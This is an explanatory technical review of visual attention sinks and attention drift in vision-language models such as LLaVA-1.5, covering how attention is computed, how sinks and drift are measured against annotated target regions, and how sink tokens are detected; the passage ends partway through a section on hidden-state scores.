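# Visual attention sinks and attention drift in vision-language models: how to measure them, what they cause, and what the fixes achieve

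## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what attention sinks and drift are

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text, usually a question, and answers in text. Most VLMs combine an image encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors, with a language model called the decoder. The decoder reads those vectors together with the question and writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It draws on the image through attention, a mechanism that assigns a numerical weight to each image vector and text token it can read. The image weights can be shown as a heat map over the picture, and some engineering methods assume that this map shows what the model used. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that crop the image to the brightest region, delete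 the dimmest patches to save computation, or reweight attention to try to reduce errors.

A handful of image patches, often plain background, collect a large part of the attention weight whatever the question. Researchers call them visual attention sinks. As the answer grows, weight also shifts away from the image, or from the relevant part of the image to another part. This is called visual attention drift. Many papers attribute hallucinations, which are statements in an answer that the image does not support, to one or both. In other experiments, the answers hardly depend on the sinks, in which case the damage is to the attention heat map and whatever relies on it.

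### One picture and one question

LLaVA-1.5-7B is small and old by 2026 standards, but much of the work on sinks and drift used it, and many newer open models keep its general design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and its language model is Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Meta's Llama 2. A small network called the projector connects the two. Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a table with a knife and a cup on it and asks, "What is next to the knife?"

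The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, arranged in 24 rows of 24, and passes them through its 24 layers. Patches exchange information in those layers, so the output vector for a patch of bare tabletop may contain information about the knife or the scene as a whole.

The projector then maps each of the 576 vectors into the space in which the decoder represents words. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer projector, whereas the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* introduced earlier in 2023, used a single matrix. Some other VLMs use a resampler, which condenses the image into fewer vectors. LLaVA's projector keeps one vector per patch, so each visual token (one vector in the decoder's input that stands for a patch of the image) still has a position in the 24 by 24 grid, which is needed to draw the heat map.

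The decoder receives a single sequence made up of a beginning-of-text marker, a fixed system prompt with general instructions, the 576 visual tokens, and the question. Most of these tokens are visual. In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) compare the 576 visual tokens with 21 instruction tokens. Larger images widen the gap, and a later LLaVA model produces 2,304 visual tokens for an image of 672 by 672 pixels.

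Every token carries a running vector of 4,096 numbers, its hidden state, through the decoder's 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds an update to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

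$$X^{l+1} = X^{l} + \Delta X^{l}_{\text{attn}} + \Delta X^{l}_{\text{ffn}}$$

After the last layer, the decoder uses the hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, say "A", appends it to the sequence and runs again to produce the next, say "cup". It repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

### Queries, keys, values, and weights that sum to 1

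An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in this decoder. For every token, a head multiplies the hidden state by learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token and the key of an earlier one determine how strongly the two match. The value is the content that the earlier token contributes. If $q_i$ is the query of the current token, $k_j$ the key of token $j$, and $d_k$ the length of these vectors, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

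$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

This is the softmax function. The head sums the values, each multiplied by its weight, then multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream of token $i$. The denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the weights of one head for one token always sum to 1. A head therefore cannot attend to nothing, and it can put more weight on one token only by taking weight from the others.

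The image attention share is the fraction of all attention, over text and image together, that lands on visual tokens. The in-image share is the fraction of the attention on the image that one patch or region receives. If the decoder spread its image attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 patches, each would have an in-image share of 1/576, or 0.17%. A patch at 100 times that level holds about 17%, and five such patches would leave 13% for the other 571. A patch's share of all attention also depends on the image attention share. If the whole image receives a fifth of all attention, a patch with 17% of the image attention has about 3.5% of the total. The in-image share at a given multiple of uniform depends on the size of the grid. With 2,304 visual tokens, 100 times uniform is only 4.3%.

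### The text sink

Suppose an attention head's queries match people's names, and the decoder is processing "mat" in "The cat slept on the mat". No earlier token is a name, but the head's weights must still sum to 1. Language models tend to handle this by giving the first token a key that scores well against almost any query. If "The" scored 3 and each of the other five words scored −2, softmax would give "The" 97% of the weight. A text token that draws much attention whatever its content is called a text sink, and it is often the first token in the sequence.

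The explanation comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They add that the first tokens suit the role because almost every token in the sequence can attend to them. To test whether the position or the meaning of these tokens mattered, they ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a memory of 1,024 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 5,158 with only the most recent tokens in memory and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in the opening positions, but their content hardly mattered.

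A sink can have a large attention weight but little influence. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, and Zhang and colleagues describe the value of a text sink as close to zero. A head with 97% of its weight on such a token therefore adds very little to the residual stream for the current word. The argument about how much harm image sinks do depends largely on whether their values are also close to zero.

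### The visual attention sink and the two forms of drift

A visual attention sink is a visual token that receives high attention regardless of the question. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5-7B, using a picture with a knife and a cup. When the text token changes from "knife" to "cup", attention should move from one object to the other, but a few patches unrelated to either object receive high attention both times. A patch that receives high attention only for "knife", but lies off the knife, is a different kind of error. Zhang and colleagues count a token as a sink if it receives at least 100 times the uniform share of attention and lies outside the target region, the part of the image that holds the evidence for the question. By this criterion some current models have hardly any sinks, so the phenomenon is common but not universal.

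Visual attention drift is the movement of attention away from relevant visual evidence as the model generates its answer. It takes two forms, which can look the same if we measure only the relevant patches' share of total attention. In the table example, suppose that at the first word of the answer, the image receives 30% of all attention and the patches showing the knife receive 40% of that, or 12% of the total. In image-attention decay, the image's share of attention falls as the answer grows longer. If it falls to 7.5% while the knife keeps its 40% of the image's attention, the knife ends with 3% of the total. In spatial drift, attention moves from the target region to other patches in the image. If the image keeps its 30% but the knife's part of it falls to 10%, the knife also ends with 3% of the total. Increasing attention to the whole image would help with decay, but in spatial drift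 most of the extra attention would go to the wrong patches.

Decay in attention to the image is easy to find. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that this attention peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens, then declines steadily as attention shifts to the model's own earlier words. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, whether a picture contained a gray wall. With reasoning of ordinary length, the model answered correctly. When they artificially lengthened the reasoning, attention shifted from the visual tokens to tokens near the end of the instruction. Their heat maps also show that the reasoning model's attention was sparse and scattered across the image, while a comparable non-reasoning model's was concentrated on the relevant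 regions, but this compares two models rather than early and late steps of one answer.

Attention can move around an image without drifting. *VisionPulse* (2026) follows Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking through its reasoning and finds that attention to the image rises when the text confirms a visual detail, such as a handle, and falls during steps that only compare answer options. The patches that matter also change along the way, so movement can be called drift only if we know where the evidence for the current step lies. A falling share of attention on the image also doesn't prove that the image no longer affects the computation, because the question's words attended to it earlier and their representations can still carry information from it. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) warn against that inference for this reason among others in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*,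 and they block the model's access to the image instead of reading its attention weights.

Papers use "attention drift" to mean different things. *BOS Summary* (2026) uses it for the loss of attention to the instruction as well as to the image. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it for the change in attention from one layer to the next.

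### Early history, 2023 to March 2025

Xiao and colleagues described the text sink in September 2023. In the same month, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues reported something similar in image encoders in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). About 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2, a large vision transformer, had roughly ten times the usual norm (the length of the vector). These outliers sat on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, usually in uniform background. A simple classifier could recover a normal token's position in the picture 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. However, a single outlier was enough to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, against 17.1% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network uses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained new models with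 a few extra blank tokens, called registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later removed the outliers without retraining, by editing the neurons that create them. According to *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), high norm is not the root cause of the artifacts.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, connected sinks with extreme values in the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.2, but up to four entries are far larger, the largest about 2,000. These entries occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, called sink dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. From the next layer on, attention concentrates on those tokens. Setting the four entries to zero cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests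 from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their usual average did not change accuracy. Sun and colleagues inferred that the entries act as constants that the model depends on. They think registers do the same, whereas others think registers collect information about the image. Researchers now disagree about visual sinks in the same way. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, later traced the origin of these values to one channel in the input of a single feed-forward block.

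*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured attention in the decoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs. Visual tokens made up 64% of the input, but beyond the second layer the system prompt received 85% of the attention, and an average system-prompt token received 472 times as much as an average visual token. The system prompt stands at the start of the sequence, where text sinks form, so part of this imbalance probably comes from the text sink rather than the prompt's content. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) removed the image and kept only the text that the model had written up to a hallucinated object. The model often produced the same object again, which they interpreted as neglect of the image.

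In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied how attention is distributed within the image and attributed hallucinations to a few "blind tokens" that receive excessive attention. Other groups wrote of "summary tokens". In March 2025 Kang and colleagues introduced the name now in use, visual attention sink, after finding that these patches have extreme values in the same two coordinates as Llama 2's text sinks. They also reported that masking the patches hardly affected the answers. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) then showed that, even when the image was a plain black canvas, fewer than 10% of the visual tokens accumulated more than half of the relevance, a measure that follows each token's influence through all the layers.

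### The benchmarks

Two common benchmarks in this research measure hallucination. In POPE, the model answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, including objects that would be plausible there but are absent. CHAIR compares the model's free-form description with a list of the objects in the picture, and reports the fraction of mentioned objects that are absent and the fraction of descriptions that mention at least one absent object.

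The others test perception more directly. V* has questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box around each target so that researchers can tell it from a sink. HR-Bench has similar questions about 4K and 8K images, but no boxes. MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically although they are visibly different. TextVQA requires the model to read text in a photograph, such as a sign or a label. GQA uses photographs from the Visual Genome collection, with questions about objects, their attributes and their relations, such as the colour of the thing to the left of the lamp.

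## How to measure whether attention reaches the part of the image the question is about

One pass of LLaVA-1.5-7B over the photograph of the knife and the cup produces 1,024 attention maps for each text token, one for each of 32 heads in each of 32 layers. To find out whether the model attended to the knife, a researcher has to reduce these maps to one number. The researcher must choose which questions to use, which text token's attention to read, which layers and heads to include, and what total to measure the weight against. Papers differ on all four choices, so their figures for "attention on the target" are rarely comparable.

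### Questions with a box around the evidence

The measurement requires images in which people have marked the target region. V* marks it with a box, which covers only 0.3% to 0.4% of the visual tokens in the experiments of Zhang, Martin and colleagues. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) uses TextVQA, with a box around the text that answers each question, partly because a model can hardly guess such an answer from the rest of the scene. RefCOCO pairs photographs with short phrases that each pick out one object, and supplies the object's outline. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,597 short questions written for the study about 100 photographs from Densely Captioned Images, a dataset with annotated regions, and 1,402 of the questions have a target box.

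Measuring how much attention falls inside an annotated box requires converting the box from pixels to patches. *LOCUS* (2026) counts every patch the box touches, which enlarges small targets. On LLaVA's grid, a box of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.35% of the image but touches 4 to 9 patches, or 0.7% to 1.6% of them. Models with a resampler need a further step because their visual tokens don't correspond to fixed positions in the image. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues multiply the decoder's attention to each visual token by the resampler's attention from that token to each patch.

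Drawing the box also means deciding in advance which parts of the image are relevant. If the question is "What is next to the knife?" and the answer is the cup, the model has to find the knife first. But if the box surrounds only the cup, attention on the knife counts as a miss.

### Which text token to read

*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures attention from the last text token, which can gather information from the whole sentence because it can attend to every token before it. *LOCUS* and *MLLMs Know Where to Look* measure it from the position where the decoder predicts the first word of the answer. Both methods measure attention only once, before the answer begins, so they cannot show drift. They can also miss information already passed from the image to earlier words of the question.

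Zhang, Martin and colleagues instead average attention over all the question's tokens. This includes "knife", but also "is" and "the", which don't refer to any part of the image. Measuring attention from the generated tokens follows the answer as the model writes it, but the relevant region may change from one step to the next. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports attention from the instruction tokens to show how the model links language to objects, and from the action tokens to show where it attends when it chooses a movement.

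For one layer with $H$ heads, and a set $Q$ of text tokens, the attention that visual token $j$ receives is

$$a_j = \frac{1}{H\,|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in Q} \alpha^{h}_{i,j}$$

If the researcher reads only the last token, $Q$ has one member.

### Layers and heads

The choice of layer can reverse the result. Zhang, Martin and colleagues recorded how often the most-attended visual token lay inside the V* target box. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate was 0% at layer 30 of 36, where its sinks are strongest, and 80% at its best layer. The corresponding rates for InternVL3.5-8B were 14% and 62%. No model exceeded 9% in the first quarter of its layers. Pixtral-12B scored 0% at every layer because the same patch always received the most attention.

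Choosing the best layer using the test images' boxes overstates the model's accuracy, since one layer out of 36 may do well by luck. Researchers should choose it on separate images. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) describes a way to choose a layer without boxes. A question can change whether a head attends to the image and where in the image it attends. Scores based on the second effect, averaged over unlabelled questions, ranked layers in a similar order to their accuracy at locating objects, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement). Using only the first effect lowered accuracy at pointing to objects in COCO photographs by 0.108.

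Averaging over heads hides a second difference, which Kang and colleagues set out to find. They took 1,000 random photograph-phrase pairs from RefCOCO's training set and summed each head's attention from the last text token to the image:

$$S^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \in I} \alpha^{\ell,h}_{\text{last},\,j}$$

Here $I$ is the set of visual tokens, $\ell$ the layer and $h$ the head. Most heads gave the image little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues kept those with an average of at least 0.24, the point where the curve of sorted values bends most sharply. They then measured how compact each remaining map was. They marked the patches with above-average attention, grouped adjacent ones into connected components $C_1, \dots, C_N$, and computed the spatial entropy

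$$H_{\text{spatial}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(C_n)\log P(C_n), \qquad P(C_n) = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m |C_m|}$$

Spatial entropy is 0 when attention forms one blob and 0.69, using natural logarithms, when it forms two equal blobs. Heads were ranked by how often they were among the ten with the lowest spatial entropy for an image-text pair. Head 24 of layer 14 ranked first and head 13 of the same layer second.

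To test the ranking, Kang and colleagues compared each head's map with the object's true outline by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Higher-ranked heads had higher IoU in every model, with rank correlations above 0.7. They call the top heads localisation heads. They smoothed and added the maps of the top three, turned the result into a box, and counted it as correct if its IoU with the true box reached 0.5. On RefCOCO's validation set, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5% without any extra training. The best earlier training-free method scored 65.0%, and Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to output boxes, scored 87.0%. Across ten models, the method scored between 73.2% and 87.2%.

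The average score for outlining the object, over the ten models, was 67.1 with three heads, 64.5 with one and 58.9 with five. LLaVA-1.5-13B placed 87.2% of boxes correctly when heads were selected by both attention sum and spatial entropy, 23.9% with the attention sum alone and 31.3% with spatial entropy alone. Choosing three heads afresh for each image gave 67.4%, which Kang and colleagues attribute to heads that form a compact cluster on something the phrase does not mention. A sink can also produce such a cluster. A head with nearly all its attention on one background patch has a single component and a spatial entropy of zero, so it is essential to compare the selected heads' attention with true outlines.

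So a diffuse average map is poor evidence that a model failed to locate an object. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found the same split at the layers where sinks are strongest. Heads that gave about 80% of their image attention to sinks put a tenth of the uniform level on the target, while heads that gave sinks less than half reached 10 to 30 times that level. Evidence from localisation heads has limits, though. RefCOCO's phrases name the object to be found, but a question such as "What is next to the knife?" does not name the cup that answers it. Kang and colleagues also read these heads without switching them off, so their result shows that the heads contain the object's location but not whether the answer depends on it.

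### The target's share of the image and of everything

The image attention share, the in-image share of the target region $B$, and the region's share of all attention are

$$S_I = \sum_{j \in I} a_j, \qquad r_B = \frac{1}{S_I}\sum_{j \in B} a_j, \qquad \sum_{j \in B} a_j = S_I \, r_B$$

Suppose the box around the knife covers 23 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens, or 4% of the image, and receives 6% of the attention on the image. That is 1.5 times its uniform share, which suggests a modest preference for the right place. If the image receives only 15% of all attention, the knife gets 0.15 × 6%, or 0.9% of the total. The ratio of 1.5 measures only how the model distributes attention within the image, while the 0.9% also depends on how much attention the image receives.

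The target's share of all attention tends to fall when other text competes for attention. In one example from Guo and colleagues, Ministral-3-8B gave the image 26.6% of its attention when it received a question alone and 12.7% when other questions came first. The target's share of all attention would then fall unless its in-image share, meaning its share of the attention on the image, more than doubled. The in-image share can also mislead, because it may be high in a head that hardly attends to the image.

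Sinks distort the in-image share as well. If two sinks hold 40% of the attention on the image in the example, the other 574 tokens divide the remaining 60%, and the knife gets a tenth of that. Leaving the sinks out raises the knife's ratio to uniform from 1.5 to 2.5. The lower ratio describes the raw map and the higher one describes how the model distributes attention over the rest of the image, so which to use depends on what is being measured.

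### Comparison with random boxes and with a neutral prompt

A larger box collects more attention by chance. Researchers therefore divide the target's share by the average share of other boxes $B'$ of the same size:

$$R_B = \frac{r_B}{\operatorname{mean}_{B'}\, r_{B'}}$$

A ratio of 1 is chance level. If $B'$ runs over every position on the grid, the average is close to the uniform share. If $B'$ is only a few random boxes, they will usually miss the sinks, which makes the denominator smaller and the ratio larger, so ratios from the two versions are not comparable.

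Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues add a correction for attention that has nothing to do with the question. They run the model a second time with the prompt $q'$, "Write a general description of the image.", and divide the two maps patch by patch:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

where $x$ is the image and $q$ the question. A sink with 10% of the attention under both prompts scores 1 and stops standing out. They then compared the total inside the TextVQA answer box with the average over all boxes of that size. In LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, the ratio was above 1 in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly.

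Division can rank a background patch above the target. A patch whose attention rises from 0.01% to 0.05% scores 5, while a target that rises from 2% to 4% scores 2. Division also understates attention to an object that dominates the picture, because that object attracts attention under the neutral prompt too. The measure works best for small details that a general description would leave out, such as the text in TextVQA images.

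### One ratio across fourteen models

Guo and colleagues applied the random-box ratio, without the neutral prompt, to 14 open models. They measured attention from the final token of each question, averaged over layers, and used the 1,356 questions for which they could place a random box of equal size outside the target. They tested each question alone and again after earlier questions about the same photograph.

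| Model | Ratio, question alone | Ratio, after earlier questions | Accuracy, question alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.56 | 3.00 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.48 | 2.68 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.19 | 2.35 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 4.01 | 4.47 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.17 | 2.40 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.68 | 3.30 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.75 | 2.73 | 45.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.10 | 3.17 | 54.8 |
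| Gemma-4-12B | 1.76 | 2.25 | 68.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.87 | 2.50 | 76.8 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2.05 | 2.08 | 38.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2.07 | 2.23 | 45.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.70 | 3.10 | 62.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.57 | 2.97 | 67.4 |

Every model attends to the target well above chance, but the ratio is a bad way to rank models. Gemma-4-31B has the highest accuracy and one of the lowest ratios. Among the Qwen3-VL models, excluding the 30B version, the ratio falls as the models grow from 2B to 32B, while accuracy rises from 59.5% to 76.5%. Stronger sinks in the larger models may partly explain this, since the average includes the layers where sinks dominate.

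The ratio is more informative within one model. Earlier questions about the same photograph multiplied it by 1.01 to 1.55. To find out why, Guo and colleagues stopped the earlier questions from attending to the image but left their text in the prompt. The ratio dropped in all 14 models, and accuracy fell by 1.77 points overall. They conclude that the model gathers information about the scene while processing earlier questions, then uses it to find the targets of later ones. Unrelated text, such as arithmetic and word puzzles, gave a lower ratio than same-image questions in every model. In the Gemma-4 models, however, unrelated text still raised the ratio by 19% to 37% compared with asking the question alone, so an increase does not always come from better use of the image.

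A higher ratio can also accompany worse answers. In InternVL3-8B, the ratio rose by 15% when other questions came before the target question, but accuracy dropped from 62.5% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the answering stage, when the decoder attends to the text of the other questions. A measurement at the final question token is taken before that stage, so it doesn't capture this effect.

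### The peak, the overlap and the spread

Some studies ask only whether the single most-attended visual token falls in the box. The hit rate over $N$ images is

$$\text{Hit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{j \in I} a_j^{(n)} \in B^{(n)}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. It is useful to anyone who plans to crop the image at the peak. One sink is enough to turn a hit into a miss, however, even if the target holds the next 20 places. *LOCUS* reports the hit rate but relies mainly on the total attention inside the box.

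*VLA-Trace* adds the IoU between the target and the top tenth of patches by attention. The maximum IoU depends on the target's size. The top tenth of LLaVA's grid is about 58 patches, so a target of 23 patches can score at most 23/58, or about 0.40, even if the top tenth includes all of it.

Entropy measures how widely attention spreads over the image:

$$H = -\sum_{j \in I} r_j \log r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the in-image share of token $j$. With natural logarithms, uniform attention over 576 tokens gives 6.36. Low entropy says nothing about whether the concentration is in the right place. If two sinks take 45% each and the other tokens divide the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.58. Attention spread evenly over the 23 patches of the knife, and nowhere else, gives 3.14. By this measure the useless map looks more focused than the perfect one, so entropy needs a measure of location beside it.

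### A large weight can carry little

All of these measures count weights, but the head writes weighted values to the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite a head's output so that each token's part is visible:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

The hidden state $x_j$ is a row vector, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value, and $W^O$ is the head's output matrix. The length $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$ measures how much token $j$ adds. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds 2, while a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 adds only 1. For a whole region, one can add the vectors first and compare the length of their sum with that of the full output:

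$$C_B = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{j \in B} \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \right\rVert}$$

Vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, so these fractions need not sum to 1, and one of them can exceed 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The marker that separates two paragraphs received very large weights but contributed little. The larger its weight, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

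The same calculation separates two kinds of visual sink. At the layers with the strongest sinks, Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B and 4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. In the Gemma-4 models, the sinks' contribution was 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the whole output. A heat map of attention weights looks similar for both groups, but it greatly overstates the sinks' effect only in the first.

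The length of a contribution vector still describes only one head in one layer. Later layers may not use a long vector, and the measure misses information that reached the answer through the question's words. Finding out whether the model needed the region requires an intervention, such as blocking the region and checking whether the answer changes.

### The wording of the question

Changing only the form of answer a question asks for can change the measurement. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) put questions in open-ended, yes-or-no and multiple-choice forms, using GPT-5.1 to reword 10,000 questions from GQA and 300 from V*. Human reviewers checked samples of the reworded questions and judged 92% to 97% of them correct.

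They measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with attention rollout, which estimates how information passes through successive layers. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results from the first layer to the last:

$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

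Fan and colleagues also rescale each step, because early tokens can attend to fewer tokens than late ones. They define visual energy as the sum of the entries in the final matrix that link generated tokens to visual tokens. Rollout includes indirect routes that a single layer's map leaves out. But it uses only attention weights, so it counts a sink's full weight even when the sink's value vector is near zero. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream.

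On GQA, attention on the target box was 19% for open-ended questions, about 12% for yes-or-no questions and 13% for multiple choice. On V*, it was roughly half as high for these last two forms as for open-ended questions. They also had lower visual energy, more attention on sinks and higher entropy in the attention map. The three question forms began to differ at about layers 12 to 22. Changing the question caused about three times as much variation as changing an added instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No".

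To test whether the difference mattered, Fan and colleagues increased the attention weights for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions towards their open-ended levels. Increasing attention to the whole image raised accuracy by about 0.2 points on GQA and 1.6 to 2.7 points on V*. Increasing it inside the target box raised accuracy by about 1.3 points on GQA and 2.0 to 2.9 points on V*. The gains support their view that the lost attention causes errors, but they are small compared with the 40% to 50% drop in attention on the target. They also trained eight extra prompt tokens to restore the open-ended pattern. These raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V* from 67.0% to 69.5%, but lowered it on HallusionBench, a yes-or-no test of hallucination, from 71.5% to 68.8%.

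The form of the question affects attention, so comparisons between benchmarks have to account for it. POPE uses yes-or-no questions, while V* uses multiple choice. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. In Gemma 3, yes-or-no questions sometimes drew more attention to the whole image than open-ended questions did, even though they drew less to the target box.

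## How to find the sink tokens in a model

When someone has drawn a box around the evidence, the rule that Zhang, Martin and colleagues use is enough to find the sinks. It counts a token as a sink if it lies outside the box and receives at least 100 times the uniform share of attention. Without a box, the threshold alone can also select tokens on the target. In Qwen3-VL-2B, 25% of the tokens above the threshold lay inside the V* target box. About 85% did in InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-2B, and 5% or less did in the other seven models they tested. Most images have no box, so researchers look for other signs of a sink. A sink stays in place when the question changes, a few coordinates of its hidden state may take extreme values, and its key may point in the same direction as the text sink's key.

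### The same patches for different questions

A sink draws attention whatever the question, so the most direct test puts several unrelated questions to the model about one image and compares the attention maps. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, do this layer by layer. Under each question $p$ they take the 5% of visual tokens with the most attention, $S_p$, and compute the overlap for each pair of questions $p$ and $q$:

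$$\text{overlap}(p, q) = \frac{|S_p \cap S_q|}{|S_p \cup S_q|}$$

On LLaVA's grid, 5% is about 29 tokens. If the sets for two questions share 20 tokens, their union has 38 and the overlap is 20/38, or 0.53. Two random sets of 29 would share one or two tokens, an overlap of about 0.03.

Their second measure uses the attention scores before the softmax. For one head, they stack the scores into a matrix with one row for each question and decoding step and one column for each visual token. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into independent patterns, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ measures the strength of pattern $j$. The share of the strongest is

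$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

With three questions and three patches, $\rho_1$ is 1 if the patches score (3, 0, 0) for every question, because a single pattern explains all the scores. If a different patch scores 3 for each question and the others score 0, $\rho_1$ is 0.33. A high value doesn't prove that there is a sink, because adding 10 to all nine scores raises the second result from 0.33 to 0.98 without changing the distribution of attention over the patches. Subtracting each row's mean before the decomposition would remove this effect.

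The two measures were correlated across layers at 0.886 to 0.942 in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on TextVQA and GQA. Neither needs bounding boxes or correct answers. Computing them requires running the model once per question, saving the attention scores, and doing a decomposition for every head.

Song and Yoo found that early and late layers attend to much the same image locations regardless of the question, while attention in middle layers changes with it. In one photograph, middle-layer attention moved to the menu board when they asked for the price of an espresso and to the wall clock when they asked the time. The first and last layers attended to nearly the same patches both times. *VisiPruner* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which visual tokens are passive sinks in shallow layers, a few of them supply the image information in middle layers, and deep layers process almost only text.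 Zhang, Martin and colleagues used 150 images and Qwen3-VL-8B to compare the eight visual tokens that received the most attention under a real question with the top eight under an unrelated prompt. The two sets overlapped least at layers 18 to 21 of 36.

The boundaries between these stages differ from model to model. In LLaVA-1.5, layer 24 of 32 scored lowest on both of Song and Yoo's measures, but elsewhere in the same study they group it with the final layers. In most of the models Zhang and colleagues examined, sinks collapse in the last layer. Running the test on every layer of a new model is safer than assuming that the middle third has no sinks.

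The overlap test is more useful for describing layers than for identifying individual sink tokens. It always selects 5% of the tokens, whether or not the image has any sinks. For a V* photograph in Qwen3-VL-8B, that is 165 of about 3,300 tokens, but only about four are sinks, so they hardly affect the overlap. Tokens from a large object that matters to every question will also appear in every set. Zhang and colleagues avoided the fixed 5% by applying their 100-times threshold before comparing sets. When they replaced the V* question with a generic prompt, the sets of late-layer sinks still overlapped by 0.73 to 0.92.

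### Extreme values in the hidden state

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues need only one question, because they read the sink dimensions of the hidden state. For a visual token whose hidden state $x$ has $D$ numbers as it enters a layer, the score is

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}}$$

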